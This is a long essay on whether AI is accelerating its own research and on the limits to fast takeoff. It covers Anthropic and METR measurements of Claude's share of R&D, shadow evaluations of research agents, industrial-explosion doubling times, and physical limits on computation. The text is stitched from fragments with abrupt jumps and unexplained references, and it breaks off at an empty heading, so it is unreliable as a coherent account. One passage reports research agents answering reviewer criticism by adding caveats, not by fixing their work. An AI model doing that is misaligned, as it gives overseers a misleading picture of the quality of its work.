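*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the role of its model Claude in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work Claude had done.

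Even perfect ratings would be a poor measure of the speed of research. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when a person goes from directing it closely to supervising it, and a modest improvement in the models could move many tasks to AL4 within months. But the person may still need as long to check the result as they once needed to produce it.

Anthropic's internal study of October 2026 reported that by August, the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) that employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. The Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) cautions that these hours measure computing and tool use, not useful output. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. Business Today's *Is AI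 squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

### Speed and difficulty on single tasks

The largest gains are on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, since it depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

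Tests of research judgement are harder to design. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude where the researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The first result shows progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when they went wrong.

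METR's time horizons also describe single tasks, though they measure difficulty rather than speed. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend.

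A loop probably did not cause the original drop in doubling time, though it could have that effect. The faster trend that Globaia shows, with a doubling every 129 days, starts in 2023, and Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code until 2025. Larger budgets or new training methods are more likely causes.

The latest values can't show whether the trend has changed again and become steeper or flatter. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in METR's set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent lies beyond the data, and a few extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

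### Speed on whole projects

Most evidence about whole projects comes from asking people how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. They also cite a 2025 study which found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive.

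Such estimates should be discounted heavily. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers on this subject are hard to get. People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on them, so Anthropic did not gain four years of research.

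Outside researchers have instead tried to test AI on complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, further credit for experiments and full web access. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

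The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reasons help show what AI still lacks. Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budgets for AI models. The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. When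 Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score.

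That distinction explains an apparent contradiction with an April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the known floor and ceiling of performance in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. These agents had a score to improve, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

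OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" also concerns well-defined work. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the term for a system that, under human direction, does research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Such a system can save a great deal of time, but people still decide which tasks are worth giving it.

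### The growth rate of capability

The fourth quantity matters most for a takeoff, and the broadest measure of it has been steady. According to Epoch AI's figures for September 2026, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate, with data to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. Growth had sped up by about 90 per cent before this period, but Epoch dates that change to April 2024, when AI agents wrote very little of the code at Anthropic.

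A rough calculation shows that this slope can be explained without an AI-driven acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Together, these increase effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year, or 3.6 to 3.9 doublings. At 4.5 index points per doubling, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has. However, the compute estimates are uncertain for models released since 2024. If training compute grew more slowly than estimated, AI's help with research might have offset the slowdown and kept the slope the same.

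METR has since tried to measure the pace of progress inside one company more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it worked with Anthropic and had access to training information, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

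METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and attributed about 80 per cent of the October 2026 speed-up to AI's work in research and development. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. Most of the speed-up came from AI that assisted researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. Globaia adds that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share reached 80 per cent only recently.

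This is the best evidence so far that AI has raised the growth rate, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest, so it may exaggerate the gain. The baseline may also have been unusually slow.

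The result can be true even though the slope of Epoch's index has stayed steady. The index tracks the best score from any company on many benchmarks, so one company can double its pace while the frontier advances as before, especially if much of its progress is on tasks that other benchmarks cover less well. But if several companies had doubled their pace for a year, the slope should have become visibly steeper.

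AI assistance could double the pace of research once without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. To meet the 15 per cent threshold from Cunningham and colleagues over the 16 index points they studied, AI would have had to raise research productivity roughly tenfold, compared with the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported.

In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees said that by October the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If that were true of research as a whole, it would be near the tenfold threshold, but METR measured a speed-up of about two for the company. Progress in algorithms may have sped up more than that, because chips supply part of the growth in capability. If compute kept growing at the usual rate and the index responds to compute and algorithms in the same way, algorithmic progress would have had to become roughly three times as fast,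 still far short of tenfold, to produce METR's result.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues count this as evidence for acceleration, because the company would be unlikely to use so much AI labour if it were useless. But it also means research inputs are growing faster than they assumed. Unless software efficiency is also improving faster, the returns to research are lower than their estimate of about 1.

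### What the two sides disagree about

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei also called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Whether he is right that recursive self-improvement is starting depends partly on what the term means. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. Others, including Anthropic, reserve it for AI that develops its successor with full autonomy, and Anthropic's index found no AI research at that level.

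The remaining disagreement is about the work that humans still do. Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at this work. Even if it never learns to choose good problems, research would still speed up, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing problems while Claude did the rest. Anthropic also suspects that AI will eventually acquire judgement, as it has other skills it once lacked.

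The shadow evaluations are evidence against the first half of this argument. The agents had all the engineering skill they needed, but their projects still failed because they made poor decisions about what to test and when to start again. If most frontier research is like that, faster execution mainly produces bad papers sooner, and experienced people have to spend their time identifying them. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If most frontier research instead consists of improving known scores, the failures matter much less.

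Forecasts are similarly uncertain. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and a successor built without human help would not necessarily arrive any faster than one built with it.

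Better data could narrow the disagreement before 2028. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A repeat of METR's study would help even more. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old one after another year of better models, AI will have given research a large boost without starting a loop. If the pace has doubled again while staff and chips grew no faster than before, that will be strong evidence that the loop has begun.

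## From faster thinking to working technology

A software explosion would happen almost entirely inside data centres. AI systems would rewrite code, run it on existing chips, and find out within hours or weeks whether it worked. A vaccine or a power station also needs materials, construction and real-world tests. The technology claim is that such inventions would arrive soon after superintelligence, so it holds only if laboratories and factories can test and build them quickly enough.

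### When thinking is enough

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) describes three barriers between an AI system and a new discovery. The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of having the right idea, and some problems may stay hard even for a superintelligence. The resource barrier is the cost of equipment. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, and good detector design probably made their search cheaper, but they still needed an enormous particle accelerator. The experimental barrier consists of facts that nobody can learn without observing the world.

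To see when experiment is unavoidable, Nielsen imagines a researcher with a perfect theory of everything and unlimited computing power. This researcher would still be bad at medicine, because the theory might show that DNA and ribosomes are possible, but not that human bodies use them, which depends on accidents of evolution. Researchers need observations or experiments wherever such historical accidents matter, as they do in climate science, psychology and much of astrophysics.

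Pure thought can go much further where an accurate theory already contains the relevant facts. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, was implicit in familiar ideas about computation before anyone noticed it. But having the right laws doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out their consequences. Physicists have had the Schrödinger equation for a century, and as far as Nielsen knows, nobody has derived the standard equations for how water flows from it. He expects superintelligence to find many unknown phenomena implicit in existing theories. If he is right, more fields can advance by thought alone than it appears today.

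AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is often the first example in this discussion. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which by some estimates would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years to determine. However, it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so it shows how far AI can extend experimental data, not that AI can do without them.

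The more recent gains fit Nielsen's test quite well. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, writes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. He also writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Proving a theorem or writing a program doesn't require a laboratory, and a computer can often check the result.

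### What extra intelligence is worth

An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, applies the same reasoning to intelligence. Its marginal return is how much more a project achieves when the people or machines working on it become slightly smarter and everything else stays the same. Once intelligence is plentiful, he expects other things to hold projects back:

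- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Chaotic systems defeat prediction, so even very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- Laws, habits and governments slow down the use of inventions that already work.
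- Physics sets some limits that no intelligence can move.

Amodei is still very optimistic about biology. He thinks major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or cheap genome sequencing, happen about once a year and together account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing.

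This is good evidence that ideas were scarce in those cases, but weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because CRISPR's promise looks obvious only in hindsight, and a list of famous successes leaves out the clever projects that failed. After the discovery, researchers also had to make the edits more accurate and direct them to particular types of cell before using them safely in people, so ten times as many discoveries wouldn't necessarily lead to ten times as many treatments.

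Amodei thinks intelligence would gradually get around many of the obstacles, for example by developing tests on cells to replace tests on live animals. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, one commenter thinks he is still too cautious and asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or avoid his bottlenecks. That is a fair question about any single bottleneck, but a project speeds up a thousandfold only if somebody finds a way around every slow step in it.

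### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking (including design, calculation and writing) and two years of experiments that can't be sped up. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the eight years shrink to about three days, but the experiments still take two years, so the whole project goes slightly less than five times as fast.

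In general, if experiments take up a share s of the original time and thinking becomes A times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/A).

However large A becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/s.

| Share of time in experiments | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 5.0× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 91× |

Going from very fast thinking to extremely fast thinking makes the project another ten times faster if experiments take only 1 per cent of the time, but barely speeds it up if they take half.

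The usual reply is that the share can change. Suppose the two years in the example consist of eight three-month experiments, run one after another. If five of them don't depend on any other result, the laboratory can run them while the other three run in sequence. The experiments then take nine months, and the project is 13 times as fast as it was originally. If a better choice of experiments eliminates one of the three rounds, the figure rises to 20, and if a simulation replaces another, it rises to 39.

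These improvements are plausible, but they take resources, which can become the new barrier. Some experiments can run in parallel only if the laboratory prepares for every possible result. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different follow-up, then running three rounds at once takes 111 experiments instead of three.

Choosing experiments well takes judgement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones. A superintelligence should be good at this, though the agents in the 2026 shadow evaluations were not. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests.

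Simulation works best where the underlying theory is already accurate, so Nielsen's test applies here too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention materials science, robotics and synthetic biology as fields where simulations could often replace experiments. Ageing is a much harder case. The direct way to find out whether a treatment gives people twenty more healthy years is to wait decades. A change in the blood that reliably predicted the result would make the wait much shorter, but researchers would first need evidence that the prediction holds.

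### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress a "technology explosion". Their benchmark is a century's worth of progress in ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year and AI research effort by about 25-fold a year, measuring AI effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. Once AI matches the total human effort, the combined effort should therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

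Their model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work, but a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade would still be enough for a century of progress. They round this up to 1,000 and add another factor of ten for difficulties with experiments and equipment, which brings the required increase to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, which has no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, 1,000 times the required increase.

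This apparently overwhelming margin depends on that extra factor of ten. The calculation assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but thinking can't replace work that takes a fixed amount of time. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual speed, so by the bottleneck formula, at most a tenth of the original time can be impossible to shorten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, and the slowest field doesn't limit the others. If half of all progress came from fields that sped up twentyfold, and the other half stopped, the average would still be tenfold. They say a century's worth of development could arrive even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, provided areas such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough.

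That is a reasonable defence of their own forecast, but the technology claim has to cover the slow fields as well.

### Factories that build factories

New designs have little effect until somebody builds them in quantity. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI and robots could do almost all of that work, they could mine ore, make parts, and build more robots, factories and power stations. The industrial base would then reproduce itself without waiting for human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion".

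Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides this process into three phases. First AI systems direct human workers, then machines replicate on their own, and finally atomically precise manufacturing builds products by guiding individual molecules into place. The economists Trammell and Korinek also treat self-replicating machines as the main driver. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

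How soon people could use as much power as the Sun gives off depends heavily on the doubling time. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much, so power use would have to double about 44 times. That would take about 44 years at one doubling a year, less than four years at one a month, and about 1,000 years at ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but different doublings would involve very different kinds of construction. Human energy production is about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so only about 13 doublings could use sunlight collected here. The other 31 or so would need equipment in space, and we can infer little about how long those would take from evidence about factories on Earth.

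For the terrestrial part, the most detailed estimates come from Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses United States government tables that record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, together with data on how much equipment each sector needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest that an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The results for an economy in which AI and robots do all the work depend on the assumptions:

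| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Present production methods, with time for construction | about 12 months |
| No equipment that serves only human workers | 7 months |
| The same, with all power from present-day solar panels | 17 months |
| The same, with free energy | 5.5 months |

In all four cases, factories run at the pace of a national emergency. The strength of these estimates is that they use processes that already work at scale, so they don't depend on any new invention apart from the AI and the robots. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

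But reinvesting everything leaves nothing for people to consume. If half of output went to consumption, the growth rate would roughly halve, and the doubling time would rise from one year to about two. The larger assumption is that robots can do every physical job. The person who reposted the interview by Moorhouse (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers very little insight into how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables describe what an automated economy could do but not how anyone would build one.

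Robot production is still far from this pace. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, production doubles about every three years on average and can't rise much above the present trend until new factories open. For humanoid robots, the tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Present supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is about 30 times current production, or roughly five doublings. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond.

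Costs should also fall. Since 1976, installed solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold and the price of panels has dropped more than 200-fold, or about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, a 30-fold expansion would make them about four-fifths cheaper.

Even in a hard takeoff that took AI from human level to superintelligence in a few days, an industrial base that doubles once a year would look much the same a few months later. During those months, the superintelligence would have to work mainly with existing factories, robots and people.

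### Weak links and slow adoption

Binder's own *AI Industrial Takeoff* acknowledges that most economists expect much less, a few percentage points of growth at best, similar to earlier technologies with many uses. Part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Forecasts for software that helps office workers and for robots that run steel mills can both be correct.

The economists Jones and Tonetti explain why partial automation may be disappointing. In their model, the tasks in an economy complement each other, so the least productive ones limit total output. When they halt further automation in the model, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep getting better quickly at the tasks they already do. Past growth depended on both better machines and a steady supply of new tasks for them.

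The arithmetic resembles that of the research project. Suppose only people can do a fifth of all work, and the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. Even if the other tasks took no labour, output per person could rise at most fivefold. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to doubt an industrial explosion while some necessary jobs still need people, but a much weaker one once machines can do those jobs too.

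Adoption may also be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method and spreading it through the economy. They expect AI to take decades to spread, because organisations, habits and laws have to change as well. Electric motors did not transform factories until owners had reorganised the buildings and the work around them. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as working inventions that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

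Even a short delay matters once everything else is fast. Suppose the ten-year project had also needed a year for official approval, and that approval still takes a year now that the experiments take three months. The project would take about 15 months instead of eleven years, making it less than nine times as fast. Without the approval, it would have been 39 times as fast.

The main objection is that a country which approves new factories quickly and reinvests more of its output would outgrow its rivals, putting pressure on slower countries to follow. Binder argues that this makes restraint unstable. The objection is serious for industries that produce military power or large profits, but much weaker for a new medicine, where a government gains little by skipping the trials and may do a lot of harm. The owner of a self-replicating factory also doesn't have to persuade millions of firms to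 reorganise, if they already have the land, the minerals and permission to build. Diffusion limits probably matter most for inventions that have to fit into ordinary life.

### Working out one technology at a time

General growth rates can't show when a particular invention would arrive. In July 2026, Epoch AI complained that people who discuss the future of AI have thought hard about how capable it might become, but hardly at all about how difficult the technologies it is expected to invent are. It quoted the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, a year or two after AI starts to invent things much faster than people can. Epoch AI finds rapid improvement in AI quite plausible, but doubts that anyone has shown such technologies would follow so soon.

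It suggests choosing one technology and defining it exactly, then stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical tools they have. An analyst can then estimate how long development would take or what it would cost, and see how the answer changes if the AI workers are, say, a hundred times faster. The analyst doesn't have to imagine a superintelligence, because if a billion AI systems with the abilities of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But if the expert-level systems couldn't build it in that time, smarter ones still might.

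This kind of analysis has worked before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while a gunpowder rocket could not. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, a rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen has to weigh about 13 times as much at launch as at the end of its burn to escape the Earth's gravity. With gunpowder's exhaust speed of around one kilometre a second, the ratio would have to be about 70,000. Tsiolkovsky was right, but it took another 41 years for a rocket to reach space. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples because they succeeded.

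Epoch AI could name only one public analysis of this kind with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's design for a fast-growing power supply in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The analysis is based on the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, the payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can produce the energy needed to replace themselves.

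Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel could wear out after a year and still be a good investment. Binder therefore replaces the panels with a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system has a payback time of 10.4 days.

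That figure leaves out the factories. Normally a factory spreads the energy in its own construction over many years of output, but in a rapidly growing economy most factories are new and have produced very little. The faster the growth, the larger this cost becomes for each panel. Binder estimates that the daily growth rate g has to satisfy

g(10.4 + 154g) = 1,

where the 154 stands for the cost of the factories and machines. The solution is a growth rate of about 5 per cent a day.

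| Included in the estimate | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and power lines | 7 days |
| Also the energy in the factories that make them | 13 days |
| Also the time for processing and for building the factories | 16 days |

Across several versions of the design, the power supply's doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every link in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport. This is a limit on how fast the power supply could grow, not a forecast for the economy. Under present production methods, even free energy would only bring the economy's doubling time down to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would become the bottleneck. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips may hold growth back more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer.

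This design would also exhaust the known reserves of iodine and caesium before world power reached 100 terawatts, only a little over two doublings from today. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and redesigning the panels without caesium, which may well work but would take further development.

His project is also an example of AI speeding up one part of engineering. Claude Opus 4.7 helped to develop the power system, and Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the lightest factories that could make its components. But one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and it has to last a year. Somebody has to run it for that long, or find a quicker test and show that it predicts the result of the year-long one. If the catalyst fails, simpler ones could replace it. They would reduce the battery's efficiency from about 55 to 50 per cent, but the rest of the design would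 still work. Molecular nanotechnology would probably involve many more untested parts, with fewer substitutes.

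## What physics permits

The laws of physics limit every technology, including those not yet invented. Physicists can calculate some of these limits without knowing how a device works. In the table, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is temperature in kelvin, E is energy, R is radius, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant, and ħ is h/2π.

| Limit | Formula | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
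| Landauer: heat from erasing a bit | at least kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin | The computer really erases the bit |
| Margolus–Levitin: speed of computation | at most 4E/h steps a second | 6 × 10^33 steps a second for one joule | All of E drives the computation |
| Bekenstein: information in a region | at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | 2.6 × 10^43 bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre | E includes the energy of the mass itself |
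| Carnot: share of heat that an engine turns into work | at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) | 80 per cent between 1,500 and 300 kelvin | The two temperatures stay fixed |
| Speed of light | distance of at most c × time | 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an Nvidia H100 chip | No signal outruns light |

Landauer's bound follows from the basic physical rule that different starting states always lead to different end states. When a computer sets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before, the old value must therefore leave a trace somewhere else. If no other memory cell keeps it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites laboratory tests of the principle from 2012 and 2014.

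Only erasing information requires this minimum energy. An AND gate returns 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be worked out from a 0. A Toffoli gate keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up with the AND gate's output, and the step can be run backwards. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. In principle, then, there is no minimum amount of energy that a computation must use.

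Reversible computing takes extra time and hardware. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly and then dumps the charge, which turns the stored energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage slowly and gets most of the charge back. Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that doubling the time per step roughly halves the energy such a circuit wastes, until leakage becomes the larger loss. But if the circuit erases a bit, it loses the full switching energy of an ordinary transistor, about a million times Landauer's bound. Thornton expects these circuits to suit highly repetitive calculations, not general-purpose processors.

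In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Daniel Loss (2026) proposes computing with electron spins at 4 kelvin and estimates that a gate would need roughly 100 times Landauer's bound at that temperature, or less with better devices. But by Carnot's limit, moving one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work, which cancels the benefit of the lower temperature.

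The Margolus–Levitin bound concerns speed. A logical step has to take a system to a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the old one. Suppose the system has energy Eₙ above its lowest level with probability pₙ, so that its average energy is E. After a time t, the overlap between the old state and the new one is

S = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ),

and the two are fully distinguishable only if S = 0. For any x of at least 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over all the levels gives

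Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S.

When S = 0, both its real and imaginary parts are zero, so t must be at least πħ/(2E), which equals h/(4E). *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives this derivation in an appendix. Few systems can reach this bound. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a state with some random noise in all of its levels never does.

Bekenstein's bound is even further from ordinary engineering, because only black holes reach it. A larger-scale version of the calculation uses the area of a region's boundary instead of its energy, and *The Observer World* (2026) puts the result for the observable universe at about 10^122 bits.

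### How many doublings remain

Energy technology has little room left to become more efficient. Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, gives a typical efficiency of about 15 per cent for solar power, so even a perfect panel would be less than three doublings better. A heat engine that turns 60 per cent of its heat into work could improve by only a third if its Carnot limit is 80 per cent.

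Computer chips could still become much more energy-efficient. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far the present type of chip could improve. It adds the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Uncertain inputs are drawn at random from plausible ranges; an arithmetic operation on 4-bit numbers, for example, might need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 transistor switches. The central estimate is a ceiling 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, or 7.7 doublings, with a typical error of a factor of five in either direction. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that ceiling in the 2040s. If that pace has continued since 2023, they have already achieved about one of those doublings.

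| Ceiling | Possible gain over an H100 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of present chip technology | 207 | 7.7 |
| Landauer's bound, if each operation erases 16 bits | 15 million | 24 |
| Speed of one kilogram of ordinary matter | 7 × 10^20 | 69 |
| Speed of one kilogram turned entirely into energy | 4 × 10^31 | 105 |

The two speed figures come from Lloyd's estimates for a kilogram of material. For the comparison, an H100 counts as one kilogram of hardware. A tenth of its 80 billion transistors are assumed to switch in each clock cycle, and each switch counts as one logical step. Counting differently would change the number of doublings by only a few.

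Completing 105 doublings would take 210 years at one every two years, or less than nine years at one a month. Neither figure is evidence that somebody will find the inventions behind the later doublings. Lloyd, who started from a much slower laptop, estimated that reaching the same speed would take 250 years, and he thought it highly unlikely that progress would continue that long.

### Why Lloyd's computer is not a forecast

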